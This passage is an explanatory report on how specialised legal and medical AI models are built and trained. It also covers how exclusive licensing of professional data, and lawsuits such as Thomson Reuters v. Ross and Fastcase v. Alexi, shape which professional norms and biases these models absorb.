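# Exclusive licensing of professional data and whose norms specialised AI models absorb

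## What are domain models, and what professional norms could they absorb?

A domain model is an AI model or product that a developer builds or adapts for one profession's work, such as legal research or answering clinical questions. Most domain models today are built on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write text themselves. To adapt one, a developer needs a professional corpus, a large collection of text that a profession produces or relies on, such as case law with editors' notes, clinical records or journals. Anyone can read some of these collections, but others are closed corpora, which outsiders may not copy or inspect without the holder's permission.

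Professional text contains facts about law or disease, but it also shows how lawyers sort cases and which patients doctors tend to believe. A model that learns from the text may pick up these habits along with the facts, and its users may not notice because they share the habits. The term "professional norms" covers a profession's conventions, which are customs nobody has to follow, and its duties, which are owed to a client, patient, court or the public. The text also contains biases, which no profession would count among its norms.

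In August 2026, for example, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, launched a language model called Thomson for legal, tax and news work. OpenEvidence, founded by Daniel Nadler, runs a service of the same name that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the service had 703,265 monthly active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024.

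### How developers build a domain model

Every language model begins with pretraining. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model assign a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can write fluently on almost anything. Nobody has marked which sentences are true or fair, so the model has only learned to continue text as the writers of its corpus would.

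In continued pretraining, the developer takes a finished general model and trains it further on a large body of domain text. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) describes this as the main early route to specialised models, and gives the example of BioGPT, a biomedical adaptation of the general model GPT-2. It doesn't always work, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) points to earlier research in which extra pretraining made a model worse at predicting text in the field it was meant to learn. Where it does work, it can change more than the model's knowledge. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, built a German medical corpus out of web text, trained three general models on it and blended the results with other versions of the models. Their adapted Qwen2.5 models won about 3.5 times as often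 as before against a much larger general model, but the adapted models also had unintended changes in style, mixing languages and becoming wordier.

Fine-tuning shapes how a model responds by training it further on selected examples or graded answers. In a common version, people rank pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. A small amount of this training can have a large effect. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, cite OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, in which annotators preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the raw GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

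Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. As Guruprakash and Krithika note, this moves the reliability problem to the search step, because the model will accurately quote the passage the software fetches even if it is the wrong one.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, gives some idea of where retrieval stops helping. From memory alone, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) guessed at the law on most questions. A search tool helped, and the open-weight models that searched most gained most. But even when given the relevant sections of statute, the best open-weight model scored only 6.38, against 8.04 for the best proprietary one. The remaining difficulty was reasoning from the statute to the case. So even when a document supplies the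 rule, a model has to learn how to apply it largely from training.

Thomson combines all of these methods. According to the company's technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It continued pretraining the model on 200 billion tokens, roughly a third from professional documents, a third from synthetic rewrites of those documents, and a third from general text to stop the model losing older skills. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM Trained on Westlaw* (2026) reports from a press briefing that this stage used only the company's own content, but the technical report is more detailed. Thomson Reuters then trained the model on ranked and scored answers, and the finished system searches Westlaw as it works.

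OpenEvidence relies more on retrieval, though it is hard to tell from outside how much more. OpenEvidence (2025) announced that the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* would supply its journals' content from 1990 onward "to inform answers". Medical Economics reported the same deal under the headline *Clinical AI platform to be trained on 30 years of NEJM archives*. Retrieving text to inform answers is different from training on it, because a company can remove a journal from its search index in an afternoon, whereas text that has shaped a model's weights is very hard to remove. OpenEvidence also trains models. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* quotes Nadler on training one with the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US body that writes cancer guidelines.

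Whether specialised models perform better than general ones is still disputed. OpenEvidence's 2023 paper *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reported that fairly small clinical models could beat larger general ones on clinical text. More recently, Spichak, a correspondent for the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covered a contested study in which leading general models outperformed OpenEvidence on benchmarks.

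### Conventions, biases and duties

A convention is a way of classifying, wording or deciding things that a profession follows by custom rather than obligation. Westlaw, for example, adds headnotes to court opinions, which are short summaries of the key points of law, and organises them by "Key Number", according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. An editor decides which points deserve a headnote and where each belongs in the scheme. Another editor might have chosen differently, and no court would have objected. In a copyright case about these headnotes, Judge Stephanos Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor choosing what to cut away. In the passage printed by the ABA Journal, he wrote that even a headnote taken word for word from an opinion expresses the editor's idea of what matters in it.

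Many conventions are unwritten. Chen and colleagues observe that specialised documents nearly always follow a structure that practitioners don't state because they all know it. A clinical case report, for example, moves among symptoms, test results, diagnosis, treatment and outcome without stating this structure. The Thomson team turned this kind of unstated structure into training material. They had a language model map the facts, issues and rules in a court opinion, then built exercises in which the right answer was the set of rules that the opinion connected to the facts. So developers can deliberately teach a model these conventions instead of leaving it to pick them up by accident.

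Bias means a systematic difference in treatment or error that the profession's own purposes do not justify. Suppose the doctors at a hospital tend to write that patients from one group "refuse" treatment and that everyone else "declines" it. Treating illness does not require this difference. A model trained on those notes will still learn that "refuses" is more likely for the first group, just as it learns where the diagnosis goes in a case report, because next-token prediction rewards both patterns alike. Calling one pattern a convention and the other a bias requires a judgement about what medicine is for, and the training procedure does not include that judgement unless a developer adds it.

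A duty is an obligation that a professional owes to a client, a patient, a court or the public. A lawyer, for example, must keep a client's confidences and may face discipline or a lawsuit for breaking them. Text about this duty is plentiful, so a model can learn to recite the rule, and fine-tuning can make it less likely to repeat a secret. But the model has no professional licence that it could lose for a breach. Published text also contains few examples of lawyers following the rule, because a kept confidence leaves little public record.

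OpenEvidence's privacy terms show how a duty can move to an AI vendor through a contract. In 2025, OpenEvidence told users in the footer of an announcement that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, did not cover their questions and that they were responsible for keeping patient information out. By December 2026, the company was offering business associate agreements to institutions, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). Under such an agreement, a vendor accepts its own obligations for patient data. Training on medical journals would not have created those obligations. In its marketing, Thomson Reuters (2026) describes its AI as designed for "professionals with duties of care and accountability", which likewise leaves the duties with the professionals.

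### Where norms can enter

A domain model can absorb professional norms through what its training corpus contains, how it is trained on that corpus, who grades its answers, and what the system retrieves.

People choose what goes into a corpus, and that choice limits what a model can learn from it. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, says that staff checked the rights to each body of content and then selected for measurable effect on performance. They have used less than ten per cent of the company's holdings so far. Even the full archive lacks some of what the profession knows. Thomson Reuters employs around 1,500 attorney-editors, who almost never write down the authorities they considered and rejected while preparing a published note. A model trained on the notes therefore learns the editors' conclusions but very little of the reasoning behind them.

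A domain model is also shaped by the data used to train the general model it starts from. Chen and colleagues concede that they had no control over the data behind their open-weight base model, Qwen. On their test of political neutrality, the original Qwen scored 51.5 and the finished model, Thomson, scored 97.3 after a deliberate effort to change the values it expressed. Without that effort, a legal product might have kept many values that had nothing to do with law.

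Developers then decide how much each part of the corpus counts in training. The Thomson team discarded over 98 per cent of the text available for continued pretraining and gave extra weight to documents resembling the tasks they expected users to bring. When they later generated practice questions from professional documents, they set 10 per cent to be asked from a judge's standpoint and 5 per cent each from a lawyer's and a layperson's. These engineering settings are also decisions about whose view of a legal document the model should practise.

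Graders bring in norms that the documents may lack. Kardos-Nyheim gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Parties negotiate it hard in most commercial agreements, but it rarely matters in a non-disclosure agreement, so a model that flags it there as urgently as the exceptions to confidentiality wastes a lawyer's time. Thomson Reuters therefore brought in lawyers fresh from commercial practice to ground the training data in what clients care about. It also had senior practitioners write rubrics, lists of what a correct answer must contain, for the hardest research questions. This probably makes the model more useful to commercial lawyers, but the priorities it absorbs are those of their clients, and tenants or asylum seekers might well care about different things.

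Retrieval can bring a professional convention into an AI system long after training has finished. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence added a feature in July 2026 that rates the quality of medical literature by GRADE, an established framework for judging how far evidence can be trusted. The choice of sources matters as much as their rating. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations the service returned for 150 standard prompts and confirmed none as invented. Most were recent and high-impact, and their concentration in particular journals varied by specialty. The study did not test whether the references supported the answers, and a count of citations can't show whether the clustering comes from the search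 software, licensing deals or the literature itself. An expert in AusDoc's *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI 'that cannot hallucinate'* raised the concern that answers based on just two journal groups could introduce a bias of their own.

### Who can build the model, and who can check it

Whoever controls a closed corpus can influence most of these points, starting with who gets to build anything. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to make a search engine that would answer legal questions with quotations from judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters declined its request for a licence to Westlaw's content, as Jenner & Block recount. Ross trained its product on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes anyway, and the trial court rejected its fair use defence. The appeal court heard arguments on June 11, 2026, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI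 Model*. Ross needed no licence for the opinions themselves, which carry no copyright. The dispute was over the material Westlaw's editors add, which is where much of the profession's sorting and selecting happens. Thomson Reuters now advertises that material as an advantage. In *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model*, Hron and Schwarz (2026) describe its model, Thomson, as "trained on content competitors cannot access".

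Control also determines who can examine a model. Thomson Reuters has given some academics access to its model and released the weights of a small version for non-commercial research, which is more than many companies do. Those academics can question the model and examine its weights, but without the text it trained on, they can't find out whether a slant in its answers was already in the headnotes. OpenEvidence admits verified clinicians, but as of 2026 it gives no access to medical librarians, whose job includes judging sources, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. Spichak found a shortage of independent evaluations of clinical AI tools generally. Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the large study of how clinicians use the service, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, according to the French-language blog post *OpenEvidence* (2026), and the journal's publisher licenses content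 to the service.

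## Who controls professional data, and what may others do with it?

Whoever holds a closed corpus can largely decide who builds domain models from it. Some holders promise one licensee that nobody else will get the text. Others keep the text for their own products, license it for narrow purposes, turn applicants away, or sell a copy outright but keep control of the updates. People in the industry call several of these arrangements "exclusive", though they leave outsiders in very different positions.

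### What "exclusive" can mean

Under an exclusive licence, the data holder promises not to give anyone else the same rights, so a competitor can't buy them at any price until the licence ends. Alexi, a Toronto company that sells AI legal research, has accused LexisNexis, a rival of Westlaw, of making such a deal with Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Alexi made the accusation in a court filing, which LawSites covered in *Alexi Fires Back at Fastcase Lawsuit with Counterclaims Alleging Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026). Alexi had a reason to interpret the deal as exclusive, because it was arguing that companies like itself had nowhere left to buy case law.

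The public evidence for that reading is weak. In a June press release, LexisNexis (2025) offered Harvey's customers "exclusive legal content", including US case law, statutes and Shepard's Citations, a service lawyers use to check whether later courts have overruled or questioned a case. "Exclusive" here describes the content. LexisNexis did not announce that it would refuse to supply Harvey's competitors, though the contract may say so. The description is also only partly accurate, since anyone may copy a court opinion and only Shepard's is unique to LexisNexis.

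LexisNexis was more specific about what Harvey would receive. A lawyer working in Harvey can put a question to LexisNexis's assistant, Protégé. LexisNexis's fine-tuned models then write an answer on its own infrastructure, using its case law and checking the citations against Shepard's. The companies also planned to build tools together for drafting two kinds of motion that ask a judge to end a case before trial. On this description, Harvey gets finished answers and no archive to train on. LexisNexis's models determine which cases Harvey's users see in those answers, whether or not other companies can buy the same service.

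Publishers can also license the same content to several buyers. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, described its 2024 agreement with Microsoft as non-exclusive, which left it free to sell the same access again. When OpenEvidence announced that articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* would "inform answers", it was describing a permitted use, which does not establish whether the licence is exclusive. Exclusive and non-exclusive licences alike can restrict use or allow almost anything. The same distinction applies to the content that OpenEvidence licenses from the publisher of *JAMA*.

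Thomson Reuters needs no licence to train on Westlaw, because it owns the editorial material and sells the AI products built on it. Training has become fairly cheap. LawSites reports that the company spent about $40 million over two years on its Thomson model, and that the final training run cost $450,000. The company changed its open-weight base model close to half a dozen times during that work. A competitor could download the same base model and might well afford the computing, but it could not get the text or the editors who write it. Ownership also has no expiry date, unlike most exclusive licences. Thomson Reuters has begun talking to large law firms about licensing the finished model and fine-tuning it on their own documents, so outsiders may be able to use and adapt the model without seeing the text it was trained on.

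A holder can also shut everyone out by refusing to license. Alexi counts only three comprehensive databases of primary law (statutes, regulations and court decisions) in the world: Westlaw, LexisNexis and the collection built by the research companies Fastcase and vLex, which the legal software company Clio bought for $1 billion in November 2025. Alexi alleges that Westlaw and LexisNexis do not license their databases for use in independent AI companies' software, and that Fastcase was the only one of the three that did. LawSites reports that Clio's chief financial officer gave the same count and predicted that many competitors would find it increasingly hard to keep up. Their agreement is more persuasive because Alexi and Clio are on opposite sides of a lawsuit, although Clio also has an interest in describing its new database as rare. Free collections of court opinions also exist, but Alexi's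 claim is about comprehensive databases.

### Buying a database without securing its updates

Ross Intelligence, the start-up that Thomson Reuters turned down, licensed case law from Casemaker, a smaller legal research company, in September 2017. According to *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues* (Ambrogi, 2026), Ross paid $900,000 for Casemaker's database and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for new decisions. Ross could use the database indefinitely. The right to updates lasted three years at a time and renewed automatically unless Ross gave notice.

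At those prices, 18 years of updates would have cost Ross as much as the database itself. But a legal database without updates soon becomes dangerous to rely on. Ross lost its feed of updates on January 31, 2021, the day it shut down its platform. A search tool that used only that copy today would present *Roe v. Wade* as good law, because the Supreme Court did not overrule it until June 2022. Training a model on the old copy would not help, because the copy contains no later decisions. Whoever controls the feed can therefore cripple a product even when its owner has a permanent right to the underlying database.

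After the sale, Casemaker merged with Fastcase at the end of 2020, Fastcase merged with vLex in 2023, and Clio then bought the combined company, including Casemaker's database. In June 2026 Andrew Arruda, a co-founder of Ross, emailed Clio's chief executive, Jack Newton, to say that Ross was restarting and wanted its updates to resume. Clio refused. On October 22, after four months of emails and lawyers' letters, Clio sued in a federal court in Virginia. It is asking the court to declare that it need not supply any decisions issued since the shutdown. Clio has not tried to stop the relaunch or to take away whatever rights Ross has in the older cases.

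Much of the dispute is about what two short emails from February 2021 meant. A Fastcase vice president wrote to Arruda that the company expected to pause invoicing and wanted to check first. Arruda agreed that things were "on pause for now". Ross now argues that both sides suspended the agreement while it fought Thomson Reuters, and that the update service kept renewing and runs until 2029. Clio replies that the emails were only about invoices and that nobody could change the contract without a signed document. It also alleges that Ross had stopped paying for updates by mid-2020. Ross points to nine wire transfers from 2019 and 2020, which Clio says paid for a separate licence covering statutes and regulations.

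The emails seem a weak basis for arguing that the contract remained in force through more than five years of silence. Ross has a stronger argument about the notice. It says the contract required notice and 30 days to fix a breach before anyone could cancel, and Newton sent a notice only in September 2026. Arruda offered to pay the same day and asked for an invoice, which Clio has declined to send. Clio answers that such a long failure to pay excuses it from supplying updates, whether or not it formally cancelled.

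### What counts as "internal research"

Alexi's dispute with Fastcase is about how a licensee may use the text it licenses. In 2021 Alexi, then spelled Alexsei, sold legal memos in which its research attorneys answered customers' questions, with help from software that found relevant passages. That December it licensed US case law from Fastcase, with daily updates. This was almost a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the two companies did not foresee how their agreement would apply to a chatbot.

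In July 2026, LawSites set out the main clauses of Alexi's data agreement with Fastcase. Section 1.7 permitted use only for "internal research purposes" and ruled out commercial use and any use competitive with Fastcase. Section 2.2 barred Alexi from selling, publishing, copying or distributing the data without consent. Section 5.2 allowed termination for a material breach, but only after 30 days' written notice and a chance to fix it.

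Alexi later automated its memos and moved to a subscription service called Advanced Legal Reasoning. Users can ask a chat interface questions and follow-ups, have it draft arguments and letters, and open the full text of cases. On October 27, 2025, vLex sent Alexi a notice of breach. Fastcase sued 30 days later, on November 26, and stopped the daily updates in early December. Alexi has given the date they stopped as both December 3 and December 6.

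In its complaint, Fastcase (2025) interprets "internal research" as research that Alexi's own staff lawyers did while preparing memos. It says it gave Alexi a start-up discount for that limited use. Fastcase argues that research stops being internal once customers direct it themselves, even if Alexi's software does the work on Alexi's servers. In a June 2026 brief, Fastcase (2026) added that calling the software a "research agent" makes no difference.

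Alexi answers that only its own software has searched the Fastcase data. It says customers type a question and read a written analysis, much as before, and that the chat interface only makes the exchange faster. Alexi also points out that the agreement does not contain the word "human", and argues that research by its software inside its own systems is therefore internal in the ordinary sense. On this basis, Alexi (2026) argued in its June 2026 brief that it had complied with section 1.7 throughout.

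"Internal" could refer to where the research happens or to who directs it. In 2021 the distinction hardly mattered, because Alexi's employees did the research in its offices with its tools. Because the wording fits either meaning, a court would have to look at what the companies intended.

The ban on commercial use is awkward for both companies. Read literally, it would have prohibited Alexi's original business of selling memos. Fastcase says it licensed the data for that business, so Fastcase can't mean that every paid product breaks the contract. Alexi says the clause was meant to prevent bulk resale and a traditional search service like Fastcase's own, citing the Fastcase employee who drafted the contract. Fastcase says that Alexi now sells subscriptions to legal research software, which is Fastcase's market too. Alexi responds that Fastcase has not shown that it lost a single subscriber.

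Alexi also relies on what Fastcase knew. It says Fastcase's chief product officer approved public links to cases in January 2022, and that Fastcase later helped make the links work. In 2023, vLex gave Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, an award and praised Alexi's AI memo tool by name. If these accounts are right, it is hard to argue that the AI memos or the links surprised Fastcase. The accounts are weaker evidence that Fastcase knew about any features Alexi added later.

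Alexi says the whole dispute is a pretext. The 2021 agreement gave anyone who acquired Alexi an option to buy Fastcase's full archive of US case law, with no restrictions and for what Alexi describes as a nominal price. Alexi calls this the only realistic foothold for anyone building a new comprehensive database. It alleges that Clio discovered the option while preparing to buy vLex. Fastcase's founder, Ed Walters, then allegedly called Doble, asked him to give up the option for nothing, and warned that "there would be trouble" if he refused. The breach notice arrived a week later. Clio calls the allegations baseless, and Fastcase argues that its motives don't matter if Alexi broke the contract. The timing looks suspicious, but Fastcase could have a selfish reason to enforce the contract and still be right about the breach.

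In December 2025, Judge Richard Leon refused Alexi's request for an emergency order to restore the updates. LawSites' *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports that he described the claimed harm as "primarily economic". Such harm usually doesn't justify an emergency order because money can compensate for it later. By January, Alexi said it had laid off two-thirds of its staff and a potential buyer had lost interest. Leon scheduled a hearing on the contract claims for July 8, 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled on them by early December.

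Almost all the text at stake in this case is in the public domain. Anyone may copy a court opinion, but Alexi promised Fastcase that it wouldn't copy or distribute Fastcase's files, and a contract can bind the company that signed it even where the seller has no rights under copyright. Such contracts give holders of public records a good deal of power over their customers, but none over people who collect the same opinions elsewhere.

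Based on the case, the law firm Proskauer advises companies to list each AI use in a licence, with separate terms for pretraining, fine-tuning, retrieval, model weights and outputs. These uses also differ in how a profession's conventions could reach a model. Retrieval rights alone, for example, don't let a developer change the model's weights. Fastcase and Alexi didn't distinguish between these uses in 2021, and they now disagree about the meaning of one adjective in their agreement.

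### Selling answers and keeping the text

The legal deals have given outsiders less and less of the text over time. In 2017 Casemaker sold Ross a permanent copy of its database. In 2021 Fastcase sent Alexi raw data but limited how Alexi could use it. In 2025 LexisNexis agreed to supply Harvey with answers written by LexisNexis's own models. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters expanded a connection between its legal assistant, CoCounsel, and Anthropic's Claude. Lawyers can now work in Claude and receive cited work based on Westlaw, and the service does not require Thomson Reuters to give Anthropic the archive.

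A holder has reason to prefer selling lookups, because it can count them, charge for each one and cut off a customer who doesn't pay. But once a developer has trained a model on a document, nobody can say very precisely how much that document shaped the model.

Still, four deals by four sellers do not establish a trend. Each seller may have had its own policy all along. If Alexi is right, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were already refusing AI companies while Fastcase was supplying them. Thomson Reuters also trains its own model on Westlaw, and LexisNexis answers Harvey's users with models it has fine-tuned itself. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion, that the largest legal publishers now reserve training for themselves and offer outsiders retrieval. In medicine, OpenEvidence's deal to use journal articles to inform its answers also points towards retrieval, but one deal can't show what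 medical publishers used to allow.

### Copying without a licence

A developer without a licence can still use court opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them. But its software had no way to learn which passage answers which question.

Ross got around this by hiring a company called LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 memos, according to the appeal court's opinion in the resulting lawsuit, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its software on them.

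The writers needed thousands of questions, and turning Westlaw's headnotes into questions was an easy way to get them. The passage they labelled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's software therefore learned from examples in which Westlaw's editors had, in effect, supplied both the question and the best answer. Users would not have known this, because they saw only passages from public opinions. Few other documented cases let an outsider trace editorial judgements from a named closed corpus into a system's training data, and this one came to light only because of a lawsuit.

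In February 2025 Judge Bibas, who had earlier left more of the case undecided, ruled for Thomson Reuters on much of it. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched the questions in the memos but differed from the wording of the opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them, which is about one infringing headnote for every eleven memos. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he felt able to judge the similarity without an expert because he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

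Ross relied on fair use, a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the owner's market. Bibas rejected the defence, reasoning that the public may read and copy the law but has no right to Thomson Reuters's "parsing of the law".

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists appeal briefs supporting Ross from library associations, the Internet Archive and a group of newer legal research platforms. Publishers, film studios and RELX, which owns LexisNexis, supported Thomson Reuters. Westlaw and LexisNexis compete for the same lawyers, but both would lose if anyone could train on editorial notes for free. The Third Circuit's (2026) hearing transcript shows that Ross's lawyer asked the judges to follow their own April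 2026 decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a dispute over a website that publishes building standards. He warned that the ruling against Ross threatened the core technology of the AI revolution.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Judge Bibas's decision, in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called it "an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with their owner. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

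According to LawFuel's *Thomson Reuters* (2026), the court accepted that a market in the right to train AI on headnotes is emerging, although Thomson Reuters sells that right to no one. A holder that refuses every buyer can therefore still count the loss of possible sales as harm. This reasoning looks somewhat circular, because a court could find such a market for almost any text that someone has wanted to train on. But the alternative would also be odd, because holders that chose not to sell would have weaker protection than those that did.

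The Authors Alliance, which had filed a brief for Ross, objected within days in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), whose full title says the court "gets merger wrong". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the underlying idea, because protecting the words would amount to owning the idea. Headnotes look like good candidates for this rule, since Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language and keep to 800 characters where possible, and there may be only a few ways to state a point of law accurately within those limits.

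The facts of this case weaken the objection a little. Bibas counted a headnote only if the memo's question resembled it and did not resemble the opinion. There was therefore at least one other way to put the point in each of those headnotes, the one the judge used in the opinion. Ross could also have paid people to write questions from the opinions alone. That would have been slower and more expensive, and the writers would have made their own choices about what mattered in each case, so the software would have learned a somewhat different view of the law.

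The ruling leaves open whether a publisher can copyright a system for sorting the law. The parties had asked the Third Circuit whether Westlaw's Key Number System was original enough, but the judges declined to decide because Ross never argued in its briefs that it wasn't. A start-up that copied the system but wrote its own notes would get little guidance from this appeal.

It is also unclear how far the decision reaches. The court noted that Ross's software was not generative AI, whereas most of today's domain models write their own answers. LawFuel reports that a footnote distinguishes Ross's tool from the generative models in cases against Anthropic and OpenAI. The ruling also binds only courts within the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

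Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers nonetheless expect to test the reasoning in pending AI cases almost at once. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights-holders' group that had filed a brief for Thomson Reuters, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling should concern generative AI defendants. Doubts about the distinction between generative and non-generative AI also came from outside the rights-holders' side. When Bibas limited his own 2025 ruling to non-generative AI, Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found the line murky and noted that the judge had explained little of what set Ross's system apart.

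For a company that wants to build a legal model, whether its product competes with Westlaw may matter more than whether the model writes its own text. A developer that trained on Westlaw's notes could argue that a chatbot which drafts new prose has a different purpose from a headnote. But if it sold the chatbot to lawyers as a research tool, it would be competing with Westlaw much as Ross did. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot trained on some headnotes among trillions of other words would have a better argument. The ruling may therefore most affect specialised developers, who have the most use for professional notes.

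### Buying the competitor

Thomson Reuters also faces a legal challenge over how it obtained its own AI technology. Casetext, a legal research company, launched an early generative AI assistant called CoCounsel in March 2023, and Thomson Reuters bought the company later that year for $650 million. On October 1, 2026, two days after the Third Circuit's ruling, the Rubin Law Office of Carlsbad, California, filed a proposed class action calling the purchase a "killer acquisition", meaning buying a rival to eliminate it.

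The firm alleges that Westlaw had no generative AI of its own when Thomson Reuters bought Casetext. According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal*, it accuses Thomson Reuters of then closing Casetext's platform to get rid of a growing competitor. No court has tested these allegations. Thomson Reuters still sells a legal assistant under the CoCounsel name, which is evidence against the idea that it bought the technology only to shut it down. The accusation is more plausible for Casetext's research service, which was Westlaw's cheapest serious competitor according to LawFuel's summary of the complaint, because closing it could deprive customers of lower prices even if Thomson Reuters kept the technology.

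In September 2024, a federal judge in Delaware dismissed an earlier antitrust claim by Ross, which alleged that Thomson Reuters unlawfully tied its search tool to its database of public law, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Thomson Reuters in Legal Search Battle* (2024). That claim was about how Thomson Reuters sold Westlaw, whereas the new suit is about a purchase, so the dismissal is weak evidence about the new suit's chances.

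In its counterclaims, Alexi argues that Clio's purchase of vLex and Fastcase broke the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition. Copyright and contract law mostly help data holders keep outsiders away from a corpus, but a court that finds a merger unlawful can order the buyer to sell what it acquired or license it on set terms. Such an order could require Clio to supply case law to AI companies again. A similar order would be harder to design for Casetext, because Thomson Reuters has had three years to build Casetext's technology into its own products.

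## Which conventions and biases are already in the data?

Before a developer trains a model on a professional corpus, other people have filtered and labelled the text for their own reasons. Courts choose which decisions to publish, and publishers sort those decisions and comment on them. Doctors write notes for colleagues, insurers and any lawyer who might read them later. Some of these habits make the text more useful and others have introduced prejudice, and it can be hard to tell them apart.

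### Which disputes leave a record

When a lawsuit settles, people outside the case usually don't see the terms. A collection of court opinions therefore contains a lot about the disputes that people kept fighting but little about settlement, which is one of the most common ways disputes end.

Courts then choose which of their decisions to publish. In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the US federal courts, told judges to publish only opinions of general value as precedent. In 1972 it asked each federal appeals court to write criteria for choosing them. According to an older report by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, every federal appeals court came to decide some cases without publishing a decision.

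Westlaw and LexisNexis now carry many "unpublished" decisions, but these usually count for less as precedent. Leaving routine decisions unpublished saves lawyers from reading thousands of opinions that repeat settled law. It also means that published opinions overrepresent unusual cases, while someone appealing a refusal of disability benefits may well have a routine case.

### How Westlaw's editors sort the law

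A Westlaw editor gives each headnote a Key Number, which stands for a narrow subject within a broader topic such as contracts. The printed digests group headnotes by number, so a lawyer with one useful case can look up its number and find others on the same point, even if the judges used different words. Online, the lawyer clicks on the number instead.

The West Key Number System dates from the nineteenth century, and American lawyers still learn it as students. CALI's *Judicial Opinions & Common Law*, a textbook chapter, teaches them to use digests to "reconstruct the common law" on a subject. In *Using the West Key Number System*, Silverstein (2016) proposed collecting and coding cases by Key Number for empirical research, and tried the method on disputes about how to interpret contracts. Any habits or mistakes in how the editors file cases would carry over into such research.

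A digest can only list a case under a heading that somebody has created. Librarians use the term "literary warrant" for the rule that a subject gets a heading once enough published material discusses it. The rule keeps out empty categories, but a new legal idea gets no heading until courts have taken it up. Custer (2010), in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts versus the Facts of Empirical Research*, surveyed practising lawyers and law teachers about West's digest. He concluded that it was still viable but would have to extend its literary warrant to stay relevant.

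Stefancic and Delgado (2012) argue in *Why Do We Tell the Same Stories?*, first published in 1989, that commercial indexes make research easier but confine thought to "predetermined channels", so that lawyers find it hard even to imagine reform. Wheeler (2021) explains in *An Introduction to “Critical Legal Research”* that they were writing about West's digest, the Library of Congress subject headings and the Index to Legal Periodicals. Like any index, all three file new material under existing ideas.

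Suppose an employer mistreats Black women but treats Black men and white women well. If the index has separate headings for race and sex discrimination, a lawyer will find two lines of cases, and the claim will look weak under each. Because the index has no heading for discrimination that combines the two, the lawyer may wrongly decide that the client has no case.

One defence of classification is that nobody could find the law without it. A lawyer who searches plain text has to guess which words the judge used. *The Case for Curation* (Mart, 2013) tested matching headnotes from 90 important cases in Westlaw, where people had done the classifying, and in Lexis, where software had done most of it. Westlaw's digest results were more relevant. Lawyers also seem to want categories. The first online databases held only the text of opinions, and some scholars expected full-text search to free lawyers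 from the publishers' classification scheme. But users asked for filters and headings, and the companies added them.

This is good evidence that classification helps lawyers find cases on a known point. It doesn't really answer Stefancic and Delgado, because a relevance test starts from a question somebody has already thought to ask. Their claim is also hard to test, since nobody can count the legal theories that lawyers failed to think of. And US discrimination law changed a great deal while lawyers were using West's digest, so the index can't have made reform impossible.

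### How often publishers disagree

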